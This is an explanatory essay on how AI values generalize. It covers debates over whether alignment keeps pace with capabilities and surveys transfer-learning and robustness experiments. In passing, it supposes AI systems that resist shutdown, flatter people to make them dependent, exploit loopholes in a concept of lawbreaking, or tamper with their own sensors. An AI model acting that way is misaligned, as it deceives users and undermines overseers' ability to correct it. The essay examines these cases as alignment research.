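Learning what people value is hard because they care about far more than their actions can reveal, so a system that learns from behaviour must predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the "value generalization problem" in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, and argues that human values have a structure that helps with the prediction. For example, someone who knows why a person wants money can guess what that person would think of a new way to earn it. Predicting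 values well would improve P, but something else would still have to connect P to V.

### How people come to value dogs and family

*Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* makes an argument about attachment by comparing a problem facing AI developers with one facing genes. Suppose developers want to train a system that values trees. The system will probably form a concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where in the network that concept will be or what form it will take. The developers therefore can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards the system for thinking about trees.

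The same obstacle applies to genes, which shape the brain before it has learned anything. They probably can't specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about their family, or about death. They can specify circuits that respond to raw sensory signals because, for instance, the nerve cells from the eye are in predictable places. A simple detector for cute faces could work this way. Yet people reliably end up caring about dogs, food and family, not just patterns of light on the retina. This suggests that crude, largely sensory signals can produce values that attach to learned concepts. If so, developers may not need to locate a concept to attach a value to it.

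The argument depends on genes having no way to find learned concepts. Genes could perhaps find the concept of a person if it formed at roughly the same place in every brain. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently, so a circuit that checked a fixed place would fail in them. But a difference in physical layout may not mean a difference in how the brain processes the concept. The essay's probability that genes have direct access to several such mental events began below 4%, rose to about 8% after a conversation, and then fell to 3%.

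Critics have suggested that genes can use better signals than the argument allows. Animals regulated hunger, temperature and mating long before they had complex brains, so a newer, learning brain could take its goals from these older systems through bodily sensations. In imprinting, a simple innate circuit picks out roughly the right thing at a critical moment, and a learned concept then takes over. A duckling normally attaches to its mother this way, but it may follow a person instead if it sees one then.

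*The heritability of human values* presents evidence from behaviour genetics against the related claim that genes don't hard-code a complicated set of human values. But inherited differences in values don't prove that genes hard-code them. Genes could instead act through the senses, bodily signals, or a reward system that changes with age, as when sex drive rises at puberty.

Human attachment to family shows that innate signals can produce attachments, but the example's main weakness for developers is that nobody knows which signals do this, or how. Natural selection also acted on vast numbers of animals with different signals, while developers may get very few attempts with a dangerous system.

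### Whether capabilities outrun alignment

Nate Soares, a co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, set out the opposing case in 2022. He expects that an AI system will at some point become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, far beyond anything in its training, and that its good behaviour will not carry over. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough. Humans later became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

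Soares's explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to reason and plan, because the same logic underlies all of them. Systems therefore tend towards similar skills from many starting points, but this logic doesn't determine what they use those skills for. In the formula above, many kinds of training push P towards the truth, but nothing comparable pushes V towards human values. Soares also thinks that growing competence will undermine some trained habits. A system can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on, so a trained willingness to be shut down conflicts with its planning.

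A more detailed version from 2026 starts from the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. General ability reduces almost any loss. If engineers mean to train a model on weather data but supply Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model still learns something useful. Alignment, however, reduces the loss only if the engineers have set up the training exactly right. A model with something like human empathy might spend effort questioning whether solving ten million calculus problems is the best use of its time, and score worse than a model that just solves them.

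According to the same argument, mistakes in ability tend to correct themselves. Suppose a flaw in the training data teaches a model that answers to problems with logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When the model later designs a bridge, its calculations go wrong, which gives it a reason to find the error. Now suppose that training meant to make the model kind also rewards flattery, and the model acquires a desire to make people depend on it. This desire doesn't make any calculation fail, and if the model reflects on it, it will do so using its existing values, which include the flaw. The model might correct itself if it strongly wanted to have the values its developers intended, but the developers would first have to instil that wish.

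In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith questions the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution could not have made humans care about genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it until recently. Language models, however, learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in training, before developers start shaping their behaviour. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but argues that having the concept so early makes training more likely to produce motives based on it.

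This is a good reply to the condom example, and it fits the human case quite well. People's values attached to things they had concepts of, such as children and food, and not to the one thing they had no concept of. But a language model also has a concept of disapproval, which it learned as early as its concept of harm. If human judges supply the scores, disapproval predicts them slightly better than harm does. Learning the concept of harm early therefore makes it possible for a model to value avoiding harm, but doesn't make that the most likely outcome.

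The two sides also disagree about what current behaviour shows. Soares gives little weight to models answering moral questions as competently as other questions. He is right about that kind of test, because the answers demonstrate knowledge rather than values. Carlsmith fairly objects that researchers often treat strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. A model's behaviour under changed conditions is some evidence about its values, although it can't show what the model would do if it could act unnoticed. Soares admits that his view is awkward to test in advance, because he thinks most of the early warning signs have already appeared.

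### When the world model changes

A value can also fail because the concept it rests on stops making sense. For example, a believer who loses faith in God may find that goals built around that faith seem pointless. *Ontological crisis* uses this example to explain its title, which refers to what an agent goes through when its model of reality changes.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a machine version of the argument. An agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. It now understands the world better, but its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

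De Blanc proposes translating the goal. If U₀ gives the value of each state in the old model, the value of a state in the new model is

U₁(new) = Σ φ(old | new) · U₀(old)

where the sum runs over the old states and φ is the probability that a new state corresponds to each of them. A program chooses φ, along with a mapping in the other direction, so that each model can predict the results of actions in the other as accurately as possible.

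De Blanc tests his method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. The best mapping found in ten runs matches each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and splits the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third places. The goal transfers as expected, with a value of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same mapping would give a value of 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle one. Nothing in either model of the corridor determines whether the middle place should have half the value. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

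The original goal transfers cleanly partly because the agent can see when it has reached the end of the corridor. A goal defined entirely by an agent's inputs would avoid the problem altogether, because the possible inputs stay the same when the agent's world model changes. Sensory values therefore have an advantage that the hopeful argument leaves out. De Blanc nevertheless rejects such goals, because inputs are only a proxy for what people want to happen in the world, and an agent might tamper with its own sensors.

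*The Pointers Problem* describes a similar gap between what people see and what they value. In its example, an AI system shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show. The person ranks the worlds about equally, even though they strongly prefer a world without genocide. People care about what is actually happening, not about their estimate of it. *The pointers problem distilled* points out that a system that optimised for their estimates would treat suffering as acceptable if nobody could see it.

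Tying the system's values to the hidden facts themselves is the obvious solution, but it may not work because the things people care about are variables in their own models of the world, which may not match any variable in the system's model. Sometimes no amount of evidence would tell people the value of such a variable. For example, nobody can directly observe another person's experience of happiness.

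### A person the concept never covered

Some researchers hope to avoid teaching AI systems human values by teaching them only human concepts. The system would answer neutral questions about a plan, such as whether a diamond will still be on its pedestal afterwards, and people would decide whether they liked the answers. Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, argues that this fails when plans become strange enough. When people meet new situations, they extend their concepts in ways that depend on what they value. Neutral questions and answers leave that information out.

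The concept of a person shows how this could happen. Suppose an assistant has learned the concept from millions of examples, all living humans with one body each, and has learned never to destroy a person. A clinic then makes a detailed computer simulation of a dying patient's brain. The simulation talks as she did, remembers her childhood and asks about her children. The clinic runs two copies, finds this expensive, and tells the assistant to delete one.

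If a person is a living human body, neither copy is a person and the deletion harms nobody. If a person is a mind with memories and a character, there may be two people, and the assistant has to refuse. Or there may be only one person, running twice, who would survive the deletion of one copy. All three concepts classify every training example the same way, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't help choose between them.

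People would argue about the case by asking what matters to them about persons. Somebody who cares mainly about suffering would ask whether the copies can suffer, while somebody worried about inheritance would ask who now owns the house. This supports Miles, at least for concepts with moral weight. It is less convincing for a concept like diamond, where physical facts do more to settle the question. Philosophers already disagree about the boundaries of the morally weighted concepts. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks what "us" refers to in the claim that AI might kill us all, and whether it could include AI systems.

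*Value generalisation theory of change* uses the term "model splintering" for the moment when a new model of the world replaces an old one and leaves the old goals poorly defined. People know what "prevent human suffering" means in typical cases and have some sense of how to extend it to others, even though nobody can define "human" or "suffering" precisely for every possible future.

A 2026 research proposal for building this skill into AI systems explains why ordinary learning may not supply it. A system that aims to predict may even drop the concept of a human if tracking atoms predicts better, but nothing in the world corrects a badly extended value. In the clinic, the assistant could predict every word the copies will say under any of the three concepts of a person, so it would have no prediction errors to learn from.

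The wording of a case can also mislead a system before its values come into play. Plato is said to have defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes to have responded by holding up a plucked chicken. In an informal test for the same proposal, a researcher described this scene to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic language model, as Diogenes gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and calling him too stupid to be human. The model insisted that the fellow was human and never considered that he might be a chicken. This was a single attempt, and a hard one, because the model had only the misleading description, while anyone in the room could have seen the bird. But systems that work from written reports will often have only a description to go on, and some people will write reports to trick them.

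### Good enough on the inputs that matter

Carlsmith replies that a safe system may not need human-like concepts. He accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal could lead to disaster if a very powerful system pursued it without limit. But he doesn't think developers should build systems with such goals. He wants systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power. They would need to behave safely on the dangerous inputs they actually meet, at their actual level of ability. Developers could reduce the danger further by limiting what the systems can do.

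Such a system uses a concept like honesty to test each action, not as a quantity to maximise. A system trying to minimise its total number of lies would tell one now to avoid telling five later, whereas one that only checks whether each action involves lying would refuse. The concept can meet a lower standard when used this way, because the system isn't searching through all possible futures for the one that scores highest on its concept of honesty.

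Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers. Altered pictures can fool a classifier, as with the apple labelled as a toaster, but it can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those it was trained on. However, unlike a classifier, which doesn't choose its pictures, a planning system chooses among its own plans. If its owner tells it to make as much money as possible without breaking the law, it has a reason to look for profitable plans that fall just outside its concept of lawbreaking.

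Carlsmith recognises this problem, and accepts that a system's behaviour is harder for people to predict if its motives are unlike theirs. He thinks that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to refuse power might work but would be extremely dangerous, and that anyone forced to do so should move quickly to a safer arrangement. His approach is most convincing for less powerful systems with few harmful options. In the clinic, for example, an assistant with an odd concept of a person could still act safely by asking before it deleted anything, provided it recognised that the case was unusual.

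## Experiments on which layers of a network transfer

In the best-known experiment on how well learned features transfer, the early layers of an image classifier, which detect edges and colours, worked almost as well for a new task as for the old one, while the later, more conceptual layers worked less well. The finding is sound and seems to refute the hopeful argument, but it concerns reusing features for a new task. Experiments that keep the task the same and change the inputs give different results.

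Both kinds of experiment mainly test the stability link, and a few are also relevant to use. They can't test attachment or persistence, because the networks have no values and only sort inputs into categories that researchers chose.

### Cutting a network in two

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, into two halves, A and B. They trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, put new layers with random weights on top, and trained only the new layers on B. If the copied features were useful only for A, the combined network would do worse on B than a network trained on B from the start, which was right 62.5% of the time.

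Copying one or two layers had almost no effect on accuracy. Copying three lowered it slightly, and copying four or more lowered it further. Copying seven lowered it by about 8 percentage points.

A random split is an easy test of transfer because the two halves resemble each other. ImageNet has 13 classes of cat, from tabbies to leopards, so each half gets six or seven. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also made the halves as different as they could, with 551 classes of mostly man-made things in one and 449 natural classes in the other. The loss in accuracy with seven copied layers rose to 25 percentage points.

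Overly specialised later features explain only part of the loss. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from network *B*, froze them, and retrained the layers above on B's original task. The copied features suited the task, but accuracy still fell when the cut came after layers three to six, with the largest drops after layers four and five. The likely reason is that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and the retrained upper layers couldn't fit the frozen lower ones as well. This problem had nearly disappeared by layers six and seven. The losses in the middle of the network therefore come mostly from separating layers that had adapted to each other, and only the losses at layers six and seven are good evidence of specialisation.

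Even the specialised layers made a good starting point. When the copied layers kept training, the networks scored on average 1.6 points higher on B than a network trained only on B, and 2.1 points higher with five or more copied layers.

Fayek and colleagues found the same decline in transfer from early to late layers when they moved networks between recognising speech sounds and recognising a speaker's emotion. They also found that transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Features learned from varied photos were more useful for reading house numbers than features learned from house numbers were for the photos. How general a feature is therefore depends on both tasks as well as on its layer.

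In all these experiments, the new task had different right answers from the original one. A detector for dog heads is of little use for telling volcanoes from strawberries, but that doesn't show it would fail to detect a dog's head in fog.

### Retraining only some of the layers

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, ran a test closer to the example of the dog in fog. They retrained one block of layers in a trained network on a small number of labelled examples from after a shift, kept the other layers frozen, and compared the result with retraining the whole network.

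The paper's seven main datasets cover three kinds of change. Two contain photos degraded by corruptions such as noise and blur (CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C). Two keep the same classes but change the subtypes within them, for example by replacing the kinds of vegetable in the class "vegetables" with other kinds (Living-17 and Entity-30). The other three change how features relate to the label. CIFAR-Flip reverses the numbering of the ten classes. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training photos appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, while the new photos mix birds and backgrounds evenly. CelebA has a similar link between hair colour and gender.

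| Dataset | Best part to retrain | No retraining | All layers retrained | Best part retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | First block | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | Middle block | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | Middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
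| CelebA | Last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

Some of the margins are small, and the one for Living-17 is within the variation between runs. The scores without retraining for Waterbirds and CelebA are worse than guessing between two answers, so they are presumably for only the hardest group of photos. The best part of the network to retrain depends on the type of shift.

A two-layer network shows why. Write its output as

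f(x) = v · φ(Bx)

where B holds the weights of the first layer, v those of the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a corruption turns every input x into Ax, where A is a matrix with an inverse. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the damage, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, and the last layer then receives exactly what it received before. Changing v alone may not be enough, because the old first layer can miss the directions that now carry the information. Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct answer changes sign. Replacing v with −v solves the problem. Changing B alone can fail, since a network whose last weights are all positive can never output a negative number.

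Lee and colleagues also added noise to the weights of a real network's first block. Retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer.

These results fit those of Yosinski and colleagues, because a new task requires new later layers, whereas a network given blurred images can still use the same later layers if its early ones adapt.

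This only partly supports readout stability. Before any retraining, accuracy on CIFAR-C was 52.6%, so the network's original rule did not survive the corruption. The later layers worked again once the retrained early layers gave them the kind of input they had been trained on. If an assistant's concept of harm were stable only in this sense, somebody would have to notice the shift and supply labelled examples from after it. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 such examples for each type of corruption.

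The pattern may also be weaker in larger models. In one test, a version of CLIP was first trained to classify land use in satellite images from five world regions, then adapted to a separate set of images from Africa using 62 labelled examples. Retraining only its last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for retraining everything. In a larger version, with a different training algorithm, retraining everything gave 52.9% and retraining only the last three blocks gave 52.4%.

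### Features that are present but unused

On Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues changed only the last layer and froze the rest. The network must therefore have already encoded the difference between the birds, and its last layer must have relied too much on the background. Earlier in 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues had shown that retraining the last layer is enough for datasets with misleading cues of this kind. This is good evidence that the right feature can survive a shift while the network's answers depend on something else.

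The repair required 400 photos in which birds and backgrounds were evenly mixed. Only someone who already suspected that the background was the problem could have put that set together, and this limitation matters for alignment.

Retraining more than necessary can also damage good features. Kumar and colleagues analysed this in 2022 for simple linear networks, and Lee and colleagues built on their analysis. Consider a network that computes

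f(x) = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃)

Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The third signal never occurred in the original training, so the network starts with v = 1, b₁ = b₂ = 1 and b₃ = 0. The new data contains one example with only x₁ switched on and another with only x₃. If v stays fixed, training raises b₃ to 1 and the network is correct on every input. If v can change too, training in very small steps raises it to about 1.19 and lowers b₁ to compensate. But b₂ stays at 1, because no new example involves x₂. The network now answers 1.19 for the second signal instead of the correct 1 it gave before, and the new data doesn't reveal the error.

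One remedy from Kumar and colleagues is to train the last layer first, then the whole network. Without such precautions, the damage can be severe. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues adapted a network to a stream of unlabelled, corrupted ImageNet photos. Updating all its layers cut accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%.

Later experiments show that ordinary training doesn't always produce the right features, so correcting only the final rule, as in the work on last layers, isn't always enough. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, pasted small pictures of ten objects at random onto photos and trained networks to classify the photos. They then retrained only the last layer to name the pasted objects. The retrained networks were right 15% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.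 A network whose original training included no pasted objects was right 56% of the time.

The network with more experience of the objects had learned to ignore them, because they made no difference to its task. In Waterbirds the birds still mattered a little, since the background did not match the bird in 5% of the training photos. A distinction that never affects the training score may disappear from a network altogether, and then no change to the last layer can recover it. A language model is less likely to lose everyday concepts this way, because predicting text requires them.

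### Learning what to ignore

Speicher and colleagues also asked whether a network that has learned to ignore a change in surface goes on ignoring it in unfamiliar images. They trained a separate network for each of 18 transformations, such as rotation, blur or a change of hue, using cut-out photos of objects on natural backgrounds. They measured sensitivity as

average distance between representations of two images that differ only in the transformation ÷ average distance between representations of two random images

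A score of 0 means the transformation has no effect. The networks scored 0.14 on the objects from training and 0.15 on new objects, compared with about 0.4 for transformations they hadn't learned to ignore. So the invariance carried over to new objects almost perfectly. But on random patterns of pixels, the score rose to 0.57.

This is evidence for stability in moderately new conditions, but not necessarily about concepts. Speicher and colleagues trained other networks entirely on random patterns, which depict nothing. On ordinary photos from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, those networks scored 0.39 and the networks trained on objects scored 0.37, so a network can evidently learn to ignore a rotation without any concept of the thing that rotates.

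The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers chose every transformation in advance. Nobody has a list of the changes in wording that a concept of consent should ignore, and changing one word can affect whether someone's consent to a medical procedure was genuine.

### Background features that never helped

Networks can learn shortcuts, such as the snow in photos of wolves, that predict the answer in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that networks also learn background features that do not predict it.

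CLIP is more robust to distribution shifts than most image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues first trained new networks with the same design to copy the representations of ordinary training images in CLIP and similar models. They then fitted a simple classifier to the representations of both the originals and the copies. The copies did about as well as the originals on ordinary images. On shifted versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half the robustness gap between standard networks and the originals, and they did even worse on two other datasets.

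CLIP remained robust when Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) removed images similar to the test images from its training data, so having seen similar images does not fully explain its robustness.

The result strengthens the earlier point that networks that give the same answers on familiar inputs can generalise differently, because here even their internal representations of those inputs nearly matched.

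Zhang and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a unit in a typical network learns only from examples that activate it. Imagine a unit that has started to specialise in dogs. It is active for 90% of dog photos and 10% of cat photos. The photos vary in brightness, with the same average of 0.5 for dogs and cats, so brightness says nothing about the animal. Dog photos push the unit to respond more to whatever they contain, and cat photos push it to respond less. If half the photos show dogs, the net push towards brightness is proportional to

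½ × 0.9 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2

The unit therefore learns to respond to brightness as well as to dogs. In a purely linear network, every unit learns from every example, and the two pushes cancel.

This does no harm in training. After a shift to dark photos, the missing brightness lowers the unit's activity, so the unit may fail to respond to a dog in plain view. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can cause a two-layer network with almost zero training error to make large errors after a shift. Their proof assumes that the background features change sign, which is a drastic shift. The evidence from deeper networks is less conclusive. When Zhang and colleagues surrounded CIFAR-10 images with red pixels unrelated to the labels, the colours in the network's learned features visibly changed.

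These experiments didn't test whether language models work similarly. If they do, a model's representation of harm could respond more weakly to text in an unusual style, even if style never predicted harm in the training data. Checking the representation against known proxies for harm wouldn't reveal this, because style was never one of them. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that very diverse training data helps because the network keeps background features but separates them from the important ones.

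### Forcing decisions through named concepts

A more direct test of the hopeful argument makes a network decide by means of concepts. A concept bottleneck model first gives an image a score for each of a list of concepts, such as "stripes" or "fin", and then computes its answer from the scores alone. In the version that Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, study,

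scores = Cφ(x) and answer = W · scores + b

where φ(x) is the representation from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, each row of C is a direction that stands for one concept, and W and b turn the scores into an answer.

Choi and colleagues use this structure to define two kinds of shift. In a *low-level shift*, such as added noise, the distribution of scores should stay the same:

p_new(scores) = p_old(scores)

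In a *concept-level shift*, such as a change from water to land behind the birds, the distribution of scores changes but the distribution of answers should not:

p_new(scores) ≠ p_old(scores) and p_new(answers) = p_old(answers)

These correspond roughly to changes in p(s | c) and p(c).

The model can fail in three ways. Noise may change the scores when it shouldn't. The scores may be right, but the final rule may rely on a concept, such as "water", that no longer predicts the answer. Or the list may lack a concept needed for the new images.

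Choi and colleagues found that decisions based on concepts were not inherently more robust than decisions based directly on the representation φ(x). Noise hurt both, and after a concept-level shift the concept-based model lost more accuracy than a simple classifier fitted to φ(x). Part of the reason is that each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in φ(x), so anything that disturbs those numbers can disturb the scores, whatever they are called. Adjusting the concepts and the final rule to unlabelled new images raised accuracy by up to 28%.

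This is evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that using concepts is enough to make a network robust. It is weaker evidence against the view that networks form good concepts of their own, because researchers chose the concepts here, and a network's own might be more complete and more stable.

### Objects, shapes and colours

In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) compared how well individual concepts transfer when the surfaces of objects change. Their network divides a scene among ten "slots", each of which can hold one object, and has separate parts that identify the object's shape, size, colour and material. They trained it on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids in plain colours, and then moved it to CLEVR-Tex, where the objects have textures.

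After the move from plain scenes to textured ones, shape accuracy was 91% and size accuracy 98.5%, but colour accuracy fell to 22%. In the opposite direction, accuracy was about 90% for every concept, including colour. The network seems to have learned something about colour from varied surfaces that it did not learn from plain scenes.

Tiwari and colleagues measured these accuracies after fine-tuning the whole network on the new scenes, so the results are evidence of feature reuse, not proof that abstract features survive a shift and superficial ones don't. Without fine-tuning, performance was generally poor. Colour may also be harder for this network to learn, since with few labels it did badly on colour even in the plain scenes. The colour of a patterned object is also less well defined than its shape.

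Other transfers depended just as much on direction. A network trained on a flat version of CLEVR adapted to the three-dimensional scenes after fine-tuning, though a classifier fitted to its frozen features failed. A network trained on the three-dimensional scenes failed completely on the flat ones, probably because it relied on shading that was no longer there, so recognising shape can evidently depend on surface cues.

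Tiwari and colleagues also tested readout stability once, on photos of skin lesions. They trained networks on one medical collection and, without retraining, used them to tell malignant from benign lesions in another. With labels for 1% of the training images, their network was right 74.7% of the time on the new collection, against 69.5% for DINOv2, a much larger general-purpose image model. With labels for 15%, their network scored 64.0% and DINOv2 67.3%. Oddly, their network did worse on the new photos when it had more labels. It may have begun to fit details peculiar to the first collection, but the two collections could also differ in difficulty or in their mix of diagnoses.

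Another approach gives the network ready-made objects. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) train agents on a game in which nine coloured shapes lie on a six-by-six board with a bucket at each corner. A hidden rule, such as one that assigns each colour to a bucket, determines which moves are accepted. The agent loses a point for every rejected move and must work out the rule from these rejections. The researchers then test whether learning one rule helps with related ones.

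The agents receive descriptions of the board in two formats. The feature-centred description has eight grids, one for each of the four colours and four shapes. A red square appears as one mark on the "red" grid and another in the same place on the "square" grid, and the agent has to learn that both marks belong to the same piece. The object-centred description has a separate list of numbers for each piece, giving its colour, shape and position together. Both descriptions contain the same information about the current board, so comparing them isolates the effect of how that information is organised.

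An object-centred agent chooses from 36 possible moves, each pairing a piece with a bucket, while a feature-centred agent chooses from 144, each pairing a square with a bucket. This difference could by itself affect how fast each agent learns. More importantly, researchers built both descriptions by hand, so the game can test whether having objects helps an agent to learn and transfer rules, but not whether a network would form the objects for itself.

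The same limit applies to most of the synthetic tests. Researchers can control shape, colour and background exactly, which real photos don't allow, but only because someone listed the objects and their properties beforehand. Nobody can draw up a similar list for harm. The networks are also small by current standards and often have a single narrow task. A large language model learns from far more varied data, which may make its concepts more stable, but experiments on eight-layer image classifiers can't establish that.

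## Comparisons of image models under natural shifts and with human vision

Researchers can also test much larger image models without looking inside them. They score many finished models on ordinary test photos and on shifted images, such as sketches, new photographs or objects in odd poses, and compare how much accuracy each model loses. Other studies compare the models' answers with people's. The models usually differ in size, training data and training method at once, so it's often hard to tell what made one robust. These studies mainly test the stability link, but also test use when two cues in an image conflict.

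### More robust than the trend predicts

Several shifted test sets use ImageNet classes. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions. ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and in odd places. ImageNet-A contains natural photos that standard networks misclassified. Recht and colleagues collected ImageNetV2 in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could, but even this mild shift lowered models' accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points.

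Models that do better on ordinary photos usually do better on shifted images too, so high accuracy after a shift may only mean that a model is good in general. In 2020 Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy predicted from ordinary images

A curve fitted to standard models predicts a model's accuracy on new photos from its accuracy on ordinary ones. Effective robustness is the model's actual accuracy on the new photos minus that prediction. Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary photos and 69% on new ones, while model B scores 76% and 70%. If the curve predicts 69% for A and 64% for B on the new photos, then A's effective robustness is zero and B's is 6 points.

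Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most methods for making networks robust gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Resistance to artificial noise and blur seldom carried over to these shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap.

### Texture against shape

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. They made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, each with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, using a program that repaints one image in the style of a second. One shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, the figure was 22%.

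This applies the test for anchoring to image recognition. In natural photos, elephant skin nearly always comes with an elephant's shape, so we can't tell from ordinary accuracy whether a network relies on texture or shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith showed in 2020 that a simple classifier could recover shape from the later layers of networks that mostly classified images by texture. The networks' failure to classify by shape therefore came at least partly from how they used the information they had encoded.

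Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photos in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time and was also more robust to many kinds of distortion. In 2021, Mummadi and colleagues tested whether the preference for shape caused this robustness by varying shape preference and style variety separately. They found no clear relation between a network's preference for shape and its robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. They concluded that the variety of styles in training produced the robustness, and that the preference for shape was a by-product.

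Shape is also an imperfect proxy for a concept. A network that relied only on outlines would classify a dog-shaped cloud as a dog, and it would tend to confuse leopards with jaguars, which are easier to tell apart by the pattern of their coats.

Larger models follow shape rather than texture more often. In 2023 Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape preference of 87% for an image model with 22 billion parameters, compared with 20% to 30% for most earlier models. That model had also learned from about 4 billion images, so the increase may be due as much to data as to size. In models that answer questions about images in words, the preference also depends on the prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues found in 2024 that changing only the prompt could move the shape preference from 49% to 72%, so such a model evidently encodes both shape and texture.

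### What made CLIP robust

CLIP classifies a photo by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the best match, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. In 2021 OpenAI compared one version of CLIP with ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photos. If ResNet-101 is typical of standard models, the last column roughly gives CLIP's effective robustness.

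| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary photos) | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photos) | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet (odd poses) | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photos) | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The last row exaggerates the difference because of how the test set was made. According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), its makers kept a photo only if ResNet-50 networks gave the right class less than 15% confidence. A similar network such as ResNet-101 was therefore bound to do badly. People recognise about 90% of the photos.

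OpenAI also fitted a new classifier to CLIP's representations, using ImageNet's labelled photos. Accuracy on ordinary photos rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The representations were the same, so how well a model recognises a concept under a shift depends partly on the classifier.

Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the variety of its training images. They tested another explanation, that language taught CLIP more abstract concepts, by recovering the original captions of about 460,000 ImageNet photos. Networks trained on the captions were no more robust than networks trained on the labels of the same photos. The researchers also tested the size of the dataset and the training method before reaching their conclusion.

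How a model uses captions may still make a small difference. *AspectCLIP* (2026) takes into account that many different captions can describe the same image, and reports better results on new photos, sketches and renditions. But the models were weak by current standards, so it's unclear whether the gains would hold in stronger ones. A classifier fitted to the ordinary CLIP model in that comparison was right on only 35.5% of ImageNet photos, and one fitted to AspectCLIP was right on 36.8%.

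Another explanation is that CLIP had already seen images like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP stayed robust when trained without the images most similar to the test images. In a later study, many of the same researchers separated natural photos from renditions, such as sketches, in a large web collection and trained CLIP models on the photos alone. These models did much worse on renditions. The two results are compatible, because removing the closest matches to a test sketch leaves plenty of other sketches in the training data.

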